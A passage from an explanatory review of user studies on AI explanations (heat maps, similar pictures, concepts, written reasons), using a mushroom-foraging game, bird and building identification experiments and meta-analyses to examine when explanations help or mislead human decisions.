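The four weighted sums add up to 1.5, which is the parasol's score in this network if the constant is zero. The same holds for a ResNet-50, so Grad-CAM does divide the score among areas of the photograph. But the user never sees the negative sums. Here the ground counted against the parasol, but the heat map leaves it blank, just like an area that made no difference.

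Software usually scales the colours so that the hottest area is always bright red, so a low-confidence prediction and a high-confidence one can have equally vivid maps. Each map is also made for only one species. On the same photograph, a map for "death cap" might highlight the same cap and stem as the map for "parasol", but someone who sees only the parasol map cannot know this.

Developers can still learn from such maps. *Mushroom image recognition and distance generation based on attention-mechanism model* (2022) reports Grad-CAM results for a different classifier, showing that the network relied mostly on the mushrooms and had separated them from their surroundings. It still misclassified some images. A map that highlights the mushroom lets a developer rule out the serious fault of relying on the background, but a forager still has to find out whether a particular identification is wrong.

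**Nearest neighbours.** The software runs photographs of known mushrooms through the network and stores the list of numbers it produces for each. It then compares the new photograph's list with the stored ones and shows the closest matches. A common measure of closeness is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the list for a photographed death cap was (3, 1). A stored parasol at (3, 2) is 1 unit away and a stored death cap at (6, 5) is 5 units away, so the app shows the parasol first even though the collection contains the right species. The network calculates its scores from the same list, so photographs that are close together also get similar scores, and the pictures can make a mistake look convincingly correct. The pictures are more useful for catching errors when the new photograph lies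 between several groups, because the closest matches then include mushrooms that plainly differ from it and from one another.

Unlike a heat map, similar pictures of other mushrooms add information that isn't in the original photograph, so even the ideal user described by Guo, Ustun and Hullman could gain from them. For example, someone who has never seen a parasol mushroom learns what one looks like.

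**Concepts.** The Linz group wanted to improve on Grad-CAM by relating the map to features of mushrooms that have names. Network dissection, which inspired their method, needs a collection of photographs in which people have outlined features, such as the ring on a stem. The software keeps only the places where a detector responds most strongly, then measures how well these overlap with each outlined feature:

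overlap = area in both ÷ area in either

If a detector's strongest responses cover 200 pixels, the ring covers 100 and they share 60, the overlap is 60 ÷ (200 + 100 − 60) = 0.25. In practice, the calculation pools the areas from the whole collection. The detector is named after the feature with the greatest overlap, if that overlap passes a minimum. When the detector responds strongly in a new photograph, an app can mark the place and print the name beside it.

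The method's original threshold for naming a detector is an overlap of 0.04, so the example's overlap of 0.25 is enough for the name "ring", even though most of the detector's strongest responses lie outside the ring. A user who reads "ring" cannot know this. The name also depends on the photographs used to find it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023) reports that different collections lead to very different explanations, and that the concepts are often harder for networks to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. A mushroom app might therefore identify a species more reliably than it recognises the ring it gives as a reason.

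### Separating the methods

In the third study, 501 people played an online version of the festival game in which the mushrooms appeared one after another in random order. One group saw only the ranking, percentages and edibility score. Everyone else also saw one of three explanations, either a heat map, similar pictures or concepts. Humer and colleagues first posted the results in October 2022, nearly two years before the journal version, so the experiment predates the current generation of AI models that can discuss a photograph in words.

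Before the experiment, the researchers sorted the explanations into reassuring and concerning ones and included some of each. They did this separately for each method, because a photograph might have a sensible heat map but an odd set of similar pictures.

Showing similar pictures improved decisions most overall, but the effects varied from mushroom to mushroom. Humer and colleagues conclude that established methods such as Grad-CAM might benefit users less than expected.

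It is unclear whether heat maps, as expected, helped most when they supported a correct prediction or cast doubt on a wrong one. The paper's abstract attributes this pattern to all the explanations, while *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* mentions only similar pictures and concepts. The heat map was the least convincing of the three explanations, even though the combination that worked in the earlier studies had paired it with similar pictures. The similar pictures probably produced much of that benefit, which fits what the festival visitors had told the researchers. But no group in the third study saw the combination, so nobody knows whether a heat map adds something to similar pictures or just distracts from them.

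### A reassuring, a misleading and a debunking case

Three invented cases, using real look-alikes, show how the methods can come apart on the same photograph.

In one example, the app correctly identifies an amethyst deceiver, a small edible mushroom that is purple all over. The similar pictures all show small purple mushrooms with purple gills, the heat map covers the cap, and the concept on the screen is "purple gills". All three are **reassuring** explanations of a correct output. But if the app already gives an edibility score of 90%, most people in the control group will pick the mushroom too, so even a perfect explanation can change the decision only for the few who would otherwise have left it.

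The deadly skullcap is small and brown, often grows on dead wood and contains the same type of poison as the death cap. It closely resembles the edible sheathed woodtuft. Suppose the app labels a skullcap as a woodtuft. The similar pictures show clusters of small brown mushrooms on tree stumps, which look just like the one in the photograph. The heat map highlights the caps, and the concept is "ring on the stem", which both species have. An experienced forager would check the stem below the ring, which is scaly on a woodtuft and silky on a skullcap, but nothing on the screen draws attention to it. All three explanations are **misleading**, and the similar pictures are perhaps the worst because they look like independent confirmation.

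If the app mistakes a poisonous lilac fibrecap for an amethyst deceiver, the explanations have different effects. The fibrecap has a lilac cap but dull brownish gills, and the network places it between several groups, so one similar picture shows a purple mushroom, another a white one and a third a brown one with a different shape. This explanation is **debunking**, since even a user who has never heard of fibrecaps can see that the app has found no good match. The heat map still highlights the cap neatly, which reassures the user. On this mushroom, people with similar pictures would do better than people with heat maps, even if both groups paid equally close attention.

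In two of the third study's real items, the prediction was wrong and the researchers found the similar pictures concerning. Across these two items combined, people who saw the similar pictures chose correctly much more often than the other groups. This is the programme's clearest evidence that an explanation can help people catch an error. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), another image study, found that examples helped people reject some obvious errors that heat-map users missed, but did not help them reject a prediction that confused two breeds of corgi.

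### How far the comparison carries

If the 501 participants were divided evenly, each group had about 125 people, enough to measure the effect on those two mushroom photographs fairly precisely. But two mushrooms are very few for estimating how well similar pictures would work on other wrong predictions, and adding participants would not help. Suppose the benefit varies between mushrooms with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With two mushrooms, the choice of mushrooms alone leaves a standard error of 15 ÷ √2, or about 11 points. With 20 mushrooms, it would be about 3 points.

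The small number of mushrooms in the game also affects the ranking of the methods. Similar pictures may have come first because people read them more easily, or because they happened to give more useful signals about those particular mushrooms. In the signal model, the methods may have differed in d and f, the rates at which their explanations looked suspect when the output was wrong and when it was correct. A fairer comparison of how well people read each method would use only mushrooms for which all three explanations were reassuring, or all three concerning. A designer choosing a method for a real app would also need to know d and f, which would require a random sample of mushrooms.

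The researchers had much of the material for such an estimate. They looked through hundreds of predictions and explanations to find items for the game, and could have counted how often explanations looked concerning when the prediction was correct and when it was wrong. Those rates can't be estimated from the game itself, because the researchers picked its items to include each kind. The rates matter because the overall benefit depends on how common each kind is, as the next table shows with invented effects.

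| Output and explanation | Change in correct decisions | Share in a balanced game | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reassuring | +3 points | 25% | 66.5% |
| Correct, concerning | −10 points | 25% | 28.5% |
| Wrong, reassuring | −10 points | 25% | 2% |
| Wrong, concerning | +25 points | 25% | 3% |

In the balanced game, the explanation raises correct decisions by 2 points. In the last column, where the app is right 95% of the time, with f = 0.3 and d = 0.6, the same explanation lowers them by 0.3 points, even though people react to each explanation in the same way. An experimental set with many errors can therefore make explanations look more helpful than they would be with a better model. *Reflections* acknowledges that all three studies used one model with a fixed accuracy, and that a different accuracy might change how much people trust it.

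The researchers sorted the explanations before they had any results, so they could not adjust the labels to fit them. But they chose the items partly according to whether the prediction was correct, and a heat map looks odder to someone who knows that the prediction beside it is wrong. That could make the labels better at predicting people's decisions than any feature visible to the players. Asking a separate group to sort the explanations without knowing the true species would remove this advantage and show whether ordinary users find the same things concerning.

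This study is better evidence that similar pictures help than that heat maps don't, because it could easily have missed a modest benefit from heat maps. With two groups of about 205, as in the first study, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. With groups of 125, the difference has to be about 0.35 for the same chance of detection, or about 0.44 if the researchers corrected for all six possible comparisons between four groups.

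Comparisons of individual mushrooms are even less reliable. *Reflections* separates the statistically significant main results from a number of exploratory ones, which are suggestions for later tests. Three methods and, say, a dozen mushrooms would give 36 comparisons with the control group. On average, about two would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no method had any effect. A striking result on one photograph may well be real, but confirming it would take another experiment.

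### What players had to lose

Participants did not eat the stew, so they faced no real danger. They may therefore have looked less carefully, which would make explanations seem less useful than they are. Or they may have taken a chance on mushrooms they would never touch in a forest, which would give a debunking explanation more risky decisions to prevent than it would have in real life.

The game also encouraged caution that the measure of success, decision correctness, penalised. Picking even one poisonous mushroom led to an ending in which green vapour and skulls rose from the pot. Someone who picks five mushrooms and is 90% sure of each has only a 59% chance of avoiding that ending, if the errors are independent. A careful player should therefore leave many mushrooms that are probably edible. But decision correctness treats leaving an edible mushroom and picking a poisonous one as equal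 mistakes.

If enough of the mushrooms in the set are poisonous, people could also make more correct decisions just by being more cautious. Separate counts of the edible and poisonous mushrooms each group picked would show whether people's judgement had improved.

At the festival and in the third study, the researchers also asked participants to imagine that they had followed the app's recommendation and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous. Participants then rated how much blame they, the AI, its developers and the friend each deserved. The researchers were still analysing the answers when *Reflections* appeared in October 2023.

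## Other comparisons of explanation types, and the pooled results

In the mushroom experiments, similar pictures helped people more than heat maps did, but that ranking does not hold consistently for other tasks. Examples helped people notice errors in one experiment and made them accept errors in another. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled the available experiments and found no significant difference between explanation types. Several individual experiments are more informative than this average because they report results for correct and wrong advice separately.

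### Photographs of birds and meals

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, by Casolin, Salim and Newell, is the closest counterpart to the mushroom game. Its 274 participants (133 psychology students, 95 online crowd workers and 46 people recruited at a university) identified the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture for each species. They gave an answer, saw an image classifier's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The suggestion was right for 7 of the 12 photographs, which matched people's accuracy in pilot tests.

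One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw an attribution map made with SHAP, and a third saw the two training photographs that the classifier treated as most similar. The last group saw those two photographs with attribution maps laid over them.

| What people saw | Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
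| Attribution map | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with maps | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

With similar photographs, participants made better use of correct advice but resisted wrong advice less. These effects largely offset each other, and no explanation raised final accuracy above that of the group without one. Weak evidence suggests that the differences between the groups with and without examples appeared mainly among participants who were initially at least as accurate as the classifier, and who also had the most correct answers to lose.

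In the second part of the experiment, people saw only an explanation and had to guess which species the classifier had suggested. When the suggestion was wrong and both similar photographs showed the suggested species, people with examples guessed it 33.6 percentage points more often than people with attribution maps. Yet they were no better at resisting the classifier's errors. This fits the theorem of Chen, Feng and colleagues that an explanation can help people predict a model's output without helping them judge whether that output is right.

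Examples did better in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in which people judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level. Haag reports that pictures of other meals helped participants notice the AI's errors and make better decisions than people who saw only its prediction. People who see several meals with a known fat content can compare them with the one they are judging, even if they don't know how the AI works.

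*HIVE* (2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other explanation methods on nearly 1,000 people. BagNet scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores. ProtoPNet matches parts of a photograph to typical parts learned from training images, and ProtoTree arranges such matches into a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The explanations made people trust even wrong predictions, and differed too little between correct and wrong predictions for people to tell them apart (in the signal model, d was too close to f).

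*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises how *HIVE* tested the two prototype methods. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities such as similarity. *HIVE* also sorted the prototypes by class and hid the numbers showing how strongly each one matched, although many of these models use all the prototypes together. Seeing those numbers might have helped people spot more errors. The criticism is reasonable, but it comes from researchers proposing a rival test, and the points about how *HIVE* displayed the prototypes don't apply to Grad-CAM or BagNet.

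### Tables and text

With data in tables, the ranking of examples and attributions can reverse. Casolin and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations based on features helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, while examples did not. One likely reason is that people can compare two photographs at a glance, but must know which columns matter before they can compare two rows of figures. However, Wang and Yin's measures of understanding, uncertainty and reliance gave conflicting results.

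Other experiments found that explanations made little difference. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people chose between two answers with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with both the prediction and an explanation. One task was to predict someone's income, and the other was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The explanations were rules stating which facts had been enough for the AI to make its prediction. The predictions tended to help, but adding the rules had no further measurable benefit. Haag notes that participants followed the AI more often when it was right, and that the explanations didn't change this.

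Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) showed people online comments with words highlighted to help them judge whether the comments were toxic. The highlights did not help people detect misclassifications. Haag suggests that such explanations may have little to offer in quick classification tasks. Someone who has just read an insult also learns little from seeing it highlighted. Guo, Ustun and Hullman proved this limit for explanations that only rearrange information the user already has.

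Attributions can also make decisions worse. Haag describes a 2023 experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, who asked people to decide whether a borrower would repay an investment. LIME showed how much each of the borrower's characteristics had counted toward the AI's prediction. This changed how participants weighed those characteristics and sometimes led them to rely too much on wrong predictions and do worse than people who saw the prediction alone.

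Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared explanations of a single case with rules or summaries meant to show how the model works in general. They reanalysed data from 146 people deciding on loans and 96 screening job candidates, all recruited online. The advice came from a random forest and a gradient-boosted model, both of which combine many decision trees. The analysis cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none, because every participant in it saw an explanation.

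- **When the advice was correct** (1,066 decisions), the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with an explanation of the single case. The model's stated confidence mattered more, and high confidence raised the odds 2.83 times.
- **When the advice was wrong and the model was unsure** (133 decisions), the effect depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire. Among those who enjoy it less, explanations of the single case reduced acceptance of the wrong advice from about 28% to 11%. Among those who enjoy it more, acceptance rose from 17% to about 24%.

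Cau and Spano suggest that people who like to think may use the details to talk themselves into the AI's answer. That is plausible, but the 133 decisions were split four ways, so each percentage is based on only about 33. The percentages also don't match the coefficients in the paper's regression table, which imply a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80% for the hiring task. Both sets of figures point in the same direction, so the result is worth testing again, but the size of the effect is unclear.

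### The same explanation as text and as a chart

Most comparisons of explanation types change both what people are told and how it looks. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, kept the kind of information the same and changed only the format. They showed 283 participants the records of university students in Portugal, including grades, debts and family background, and asked whether each student would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15.

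Seventy-two participants saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which facts had counted most for or against graduation. Of these, 74 saw the facts marked in colour in the student's record, 63 saw a bar chart, and 74 read a text that ChatGPT had written from the same kind of figures.

When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with a chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with a text explanation. Colouring the record had no significant effect.

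Which format misled people most depended on whether they had used AI before. When participants without AI experience were right and the AI was wrong, the text misled them in 73.3% of cases. They switched to correct advice in 76.7% of cases, so the text made them follow the AI almost regardless of whether it was right. Participants with AI experience were more selective with the text, which misled them in 36.9% of cases and persuaded them to accept correct advice in 51.1%. The charts misled them more often (59.0%) but persuaded them to accept correct advice about as often (53.0%).

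These percentages come from small subgroups. The 74 people who read the text and the 63 who saw a chart both include people with and without AI experience. Each person saw only four wrong suggestions, and a suggestion counts here only if the person's first answer was right. If the 73.3% came from 45 decisions, for example, its margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because the same people made several of the decisions. Spillner and colleagues present this breakdown as a description and did not test it statistically.

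The comparison with no explanation is also weak because it spans two rounds of the study. The groups with no explanation and with coloured records took part in the earlier round, for which the researchers had scripted the AI's suggestions. The text and chart groups took part in the later round, when the suggestions came from a simple regression model whose accuracy the researchers had lowered to match. The scripted suggestions and the model's may have been wrong about different students, which could account for part of the increase in switching. The comparison between text and charts is fairer because both groups were in the same round.

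Spillner and colleagues tested their assumption that people would read the explanations by hiding an instruction in one of them to choose the clearly wrong option. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction. The AI agreed with their first answer on that item, and people generally took about half as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with them.

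This is a problem for debunking, because people have the least reason to read an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake. Participants changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases where the AI had agreed with them.

### What the pooled results show

A meta-analysis converts the results of separate experiments to a common scale and averages them. Haag found 33 suitable studies in 27 articles. All of them assigned people to separate groups, showed any explanation during the task, and counted each decision as correct or incorrect. For each comparison, Haag calculated the following measure, with a small correction for small samples:

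effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of people's accuracy

Haag gave more weight to the more precise comparisons in the average and assumed that the true effect varies from one experiment to another. That assumption is reasonable because participants judged meals in some experiments and defendants in others.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
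|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
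| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The comparison with AI-only support involved 7,706 people. In the bird experiment, the standard deviation of final accuracy ranged from 13 to 19 percentage points across groups. With a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about 1.4 percentage points, and 0.05 is less than one point. The effect of 0.52 would be almost 8 points, so the explanation adds very little to the benefit of the AI's prediction.

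Even that small gain may be exaggerated. Without the four studies at high risk of bias, it falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (−0.01 to 0.15). The most common problem was that studies didn't say how they had assigned people to groups or whether the groups were similar at the start. Haag was also fairly lenient, rating a study as low risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan. The middle group is harder to interpret because the interval in the paper includes zero, which is inconsistent with the p-value of 0.02.

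Attributions are the only type whose interval excludes zero, but this doesn't show that they are the best type. The interval for examples is more than twice as wide and contains the whole interval for attributions, so examples could be considerably better or worse than attributions. Haag's test for differences between the types gave a p-value of 0.49.

The categories are also very broad. "Examples" can include photographs of meals as well as past cases in a table. Haag's counterfactual category includes rules that state which facts are enough for a prediction. These rules are logically the opposite of counterfactuals, because they describe changes that leave the output the same. Cau and Spano class rules of this kind as general explanations of the model. An average for such a broad category is little help in judging whether a particular method suits a particular task.

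An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), reached a similar result. According to Haag, it found a small gain over AI-only support that was not statistically significant. Rogha adds that explanations were more effective with text than with tables. With so few articles, that difference could be real or could come from the particular tasks, and Haag's meta-analysis did not compare text with tables.

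*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) seems to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Across more than 100 experimental studies, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

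This doesn't contradict Haag's result, because the two meta-analyses use different benchmarks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in an experiment reported in *AI Knows Best?*. In it, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They received advice from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. People averaged about 72% correct with the advice alone and 74% when it came with a written reason. This small difference, which was not significant, is the kind of effect Haag measured. But people with explanations were still about 6 points less accurate than GPT-4 alone, which is the kind of loss Vaccaro and colleagues measured.

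### How opposite effects can cancel out

Separating correct from wrong advice changes the result for written reasons in the tutoring experiment, which otherwise looks like almost no effect. The figures below combine the tutors and the online participants, and the last column was calculated from unrounded figures.

| Advice | Share of tasks | Wrong answers, advice only | Wrong answers, with a written reason | Effect on overall accuracy |
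|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 17.0% | 13.5% | +2.7 points |
| Wrong | 20% | 70.8% | 77.4% | −1.3 points |

The written reasons made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. Because the advice was usually right, people gained a little overall. If they had reacted in the same way to an AI that was right only 66% of the time, the gains and losses would have cancelled out, and with a less accurate AI the reasons would have done harm. Chen, Li and colleagues found that written reasons significantly affected both kinds of error, rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice, but not overall accuracy. The AI was not responsible for all the wrong answers, because people working without it also made mistakes about 53% of the time on the tasks where its advice was wrong.

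Separate results for correct and wrong advice can still hide opposite effects. Suppose half of an AI's errors come with a convincing explanation and half with an odd one. If the convincing explanations make people accept 15 percentage points more of those errors and the odd ones make them accept 15 points fewer, overall overreliance doesn't change. A researcher who looked only at overreliance might conclude that people had ignored the explanations, when both kinds had strongly affected their decisions.

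The mushroom researchers could detect debunking because they had sorted the explanations into reassuring and concerning ones beforehand. This may also help explain why similar pictures protected people from errors in their experiment but not in the bird experiment. In the bird experiment, Casolin and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for five photographs. For four of these, both similar photographs showed the species the classifier had suggested, so they appeared to confirm the mistake. The mushroom researchers, by contrast, had deliberately included errors with pictures that looked suspicious.

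That account of the bird experiment is not certain. Casolin and colleagues point out that the examples beside a wrong suggestion could look quite different from the bird being identified. Participants may therefore have missed a visible clue that the suggestion was wrong, or taken the agreement between the two photographs and the suggestion as a sign that the suggestion was right.

The near-zero average across experiments therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from similar pictures in the mushroom game. Haag's reference list includes all three mushroom experiments, so they are probably part of that average. Haag could not test whether misleading explanations in other studies had offset the benefits of debunking ones, because most studies did not report whether their explanations were valid and the meta-analysis measured only overall accuracy.

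Opposite effects cancelling out probably don't explain all the weak results. In the experiment on income and reoffending, explanations did not change how people responded to either correct or wrong predictions, and many of Spillner and colleagues' participants barely read the explanations. When people ignore an explanation, it has no opposite effects to cancel out.

The variation between studies also gives some reason to doubt that explanations often had large opposite effects. If they had, experiments with different mixtures of reassuring and concerning explanations should have produced very different averages. When Haag removed the five most extreme estimates, the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%, and the average hardly changed. This suggests that many explanations had little effect, but the evidence is weak because removing extreme results always makes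 the rest look more alike.

### Data that could settle the question

Researchers could start with existing experiments that recorded every answer, calculating how much the explanation changed accuracy on each item and checking whether these changes vary more than they would by chance. Suppose 100 people see each item with an explanation and another 100 see it without one, and about 70% answer correctly. If the explanation has no effect, the standard deviation of the difference between the groups across items will be about 6.5 percentage points. If it raises accuracy by 15 points on half the items and lowers it by 15 on the other half, the average difference will still be about zero, but the standard deviation will be about 16 points.

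This test does not require anyone to label the explanations. It can show that explanations help on some items and do harm on others, but not why. Averages for whole groups of participants, like those Haag pooled, are not enough, because the opposite effects have already cancelled out in them. A new meta-analysis would need the original answers from each experiment, labelled by item.

To test whether the effects of reassuring and concerning explanations cancel out, researchers would need a new experiment with a random sample of a model's outputs. People similar to the intended users, who don't know the correct answers, would first rate how convincing each explanation looks. Other participants would then decide on the same items with or without the explanations. If the effects do cancel out, explanations will improve decisions when a convincing explanation accompanies correct advice or a suspicious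 one accompanies wrong advice, and worsen them otherwise. If explanations make little difference in either case, they are ineffective for that task.

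## Experiments in which the explanation itself is wrong

In most of the experiments so far, people saw whatever explanations a method produced, and the researchers did not control how many were wrong. To find out how a wrong explanation affects a decision, researchers have to vary whether the explanation is correct separately from whether the advice is correct. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, did this with 136 people who identified birds in photographs. Some participants read a sentence describing the bird, and the rest saw the three training photographs that the AI treated as most similar. Each person saw three birds for each of the four combinations of correct or incorrect advice and correct or incorrect explanation, which the table illustrates with similar photographs.

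| Advice | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The AI recognises a magnolia warbler, and the similar photographs also show magnolia warblers. |
| Correct | Incorrect | The AI recognises a Nashville warbler, but the photographs show a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. |
| Wrong | Correct | The AI names the wrong species, and all three photographs show the species it named. |
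| Wrong | Incorrect | The AI mistakes a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs show Tennessee warblers. |

### Why the advice and the explanation have to vary separately

Heat maps and similar pictures differ from one another in many ways besides how often they are wrong, so comparing them cannot show the effect of a wrong explanation. Researchers can remove most of the other differences by keeping the format the same and changing only whether the content is correct.

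Varying the advice separately also lets researchers distinguish people's reaction to the explanation from their reaction to the advice. Suppose odd explanations nearly always accompany wrong advice. An experienced birder will reject most of that advice even without the explanations, and a researcher who only counts rejections may attribute them to the explanations. If odd explanations accompany correct advice just as often, the researcher can measure the effect of the explanations themselves.

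The effect of an incorrect explanation is best tested by showing the same bird with a correct explanation to some people and an incorrect one to others. Morrison and colleagues instead chose different photographs for each combination of correct or incorrect advice and explanation, using the real output of a model that identifies birds and describes them in words. If the three photographs the AI rates as most similar show three other species, the bird may be untypical and hard for people too. Participants did not all see the same birds, which limits the influence of any single photograph, but the birds in one combination could still have been harder than those in another.

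### A bad reason for a correct answer

Morrison and colleagues checked the sentences against a birding guide and called a sentence incorrect if it contradicted the guide's description of the species the AI had named. One incorrect sentence said that a cerulean warbler had a grey head. They called a set of three photographs incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one the AI had named.

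A test at the start divided participants into 83 experts, who scored 84% on average, and 53 non-experts, who scored 39%. When the advice was correct, the correctness of the explanation mattered more to the non-experts. If the published coefficients are log odds, as they appear to be, a non-expert's odds of switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one were about 2.8 times as high with correct photographs as with incorrect ones, while an expert's odds hardly changed. Experts can often judge a suggested species from memory, whereas non-experts have little besides the explanation to go on. The difference between the groups also appeared with written descriptions, although it was only just significant.

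The researchers expected confident wording to matter too. Some explanations contained words such as "definitely" or "clearly", others contained "might be" or "appears to be", and the rest contained neither. The wording had no detectable effect on how people used correct or wrong advice. But each participant saw only one explanation in each tone per combination, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Adding one confident word to a short description is also a weak test of how people respond to a paragraph of confident argument.

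Bad reasons seemed to do more harm in a small experiment with logic puzzles. In *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 19 puzzles to 22 master's students of artificial intelligence. A mock-up of ChatGPT showed the students prepared answers, 13 of which were right. Seven of the right answers came with a sound explanation and six with an irrelevant reason. In one puzzle, the correct word to discard was "flowers", because the other words were all names of flowers, but the explanation given was that they were colours.

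Students were significantly less accurate when a right answer came with a misleading explanation. The standardised effect was 0.51, which is large for this kind of test. An accuracy score picked at random from the puzzles with sound explanations had a 79% chance of being higher than one from the puzzles with misleading explanations.

Students' confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of puzzle, and Cabitza and colleagues take this as a sign that the students didn't notice the misleading reasons. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the students' errors, because the suggested answer was right and a student who noticed nothing wrong could have accepted it. Some students may have noticed that the reason made no sense and rejected the right answer because of it. Others may have started with a different answer and found nothing in the explanation to change their minds.

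The second possibility matters because the study had no group that saw the answers without explanations. A sound explanation of a logic puzzle lets people check the answer, which is Fok and Weld's condition for an explanation to be useful. The difference between the two kinds of puzzle might therefore exist only because sound explanations helped, even if misleading ones did no harm. Cabitza and colleagues also report that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which would make their estimate too low. But the session opened with nine right answers in a row to build trust, so all the wrong answers came later. If the misleading explanations also came mostly later, students may already have been warier of the system when they saw them.

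Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, included the missing comparison group. They asked 160 people online to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart, a task that few people know well. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, named the style of each building, and the researchers made sure that it was right every time. They assigned 40 people to each of four conditions:

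- no AI
- the AI's answer alone
- the answer with a correct written reason
- the answer with an incorrect written reason

The incorrect reasons cited features of another style that the building did not have, but avoided mistakes that people could have spotted from the picture alone. Everyone classified the same pool of buildings, so the difficulty of the pictures cannot explain the results. Participants could open a description of the three styles to check a reason against, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

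On the 12 buildings where people had AI support, those given correct reasons were right 92.5% of the time and those given incorrect reasons 86.0%. The difference of 6.5 percentage points is statistically significant and equals about 0.53 standard deviations, calculated from the published test result. The AI was always right, so every mistake in these groups came from rejecting correct advice. Incorrect reasons almost doubled these mistakes, from 7.5% to 14.0% of decisions.

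People who saw only the AI's answer were right 87.9% of the time. Compared with that, correct reasons raised accuracy by 4.6 points and incorrect ones lowered it by 1.9 points. The 1.9-point drop is about 0.12 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that correct reasons work better than incorrect ones, but weak evidence that an incorrect reason is worse than no reason. Even with incorrect reasons, people did far better than the group without AI, which was right 60.8% of the time.

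### A bad reason for a wrong answer

Incorrect explanations can also help. When the AI named the wrong bird, people kept correct answers more often if the photographs explaining its answer didn't match it. Morrison and colleagues' text is inconsistent, with one sentence stating the opposite, but their negative coefficient (−1.40) implies that the odds of keeping a correct answer were about a quarter as high with matching photographs.

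For the Tennessee warbler, the "incorrect" photographs showed the right species and contradicted the AI, so a participant who trusted them over the label would have identified the bird. This explanation was debunking, whereas three photographs of the wrong species would have misled people despite counting as correct. The result also fits the earlier bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, where the similar photographs mostly matched the AI's mistakes.

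Morrison and colleagues found no such effect for written descriptions, but their experiment could hardly have detected one among non-experts. Non-experts in the text group named only 6% of the birds correctly before seeing any advice. Each person received wrong advice on six of 12 birds, so the whole group of 28 had perhaps 10 correct answers that wrong advice could have led them to abandon. Overall, non-experts improved greatly with the AI, reaching 46% with text and 43% with photographs.

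To measure how far explanations lead people astray, Morrison and colleagues propose the "deception of reliance". It uses the two ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, RAIR for switching to correct advice and RSR for resisting wrong advice, and compares each between correct and incorrect explanations:

- deception in RAIR = RAIR with correct explanations − RAIR with incorrect ones
- deception in RSR = RSR with correct explanations − RSR with incorrect ones
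- overall deception = √(deception in RAIR² + deception in RSR²)

A positive difference means incorrect explanations deceived people more, and a negative difference means correct explanations did. Suppose people have a RAIR of 0.80 and an RSR of 0.50 with correct explanations, and 0.60 and 0.65 with incorrect ones. Incorrect explanations then deceive people more when the advice is right (+0.20), but correct ones deceive them more when the advice is wrong (−0.15). The overall figure is 0.25, which doesn't show which kind of explanation deceived people more in either case, because squaring removes the signs.

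The two separate differences are more useful, but they still compare one kind of explanation with another, so they cannot show whether people would have decided better with no explanation. "Deception" is also a strong word for a measure that doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive.

### What people remember afterwards

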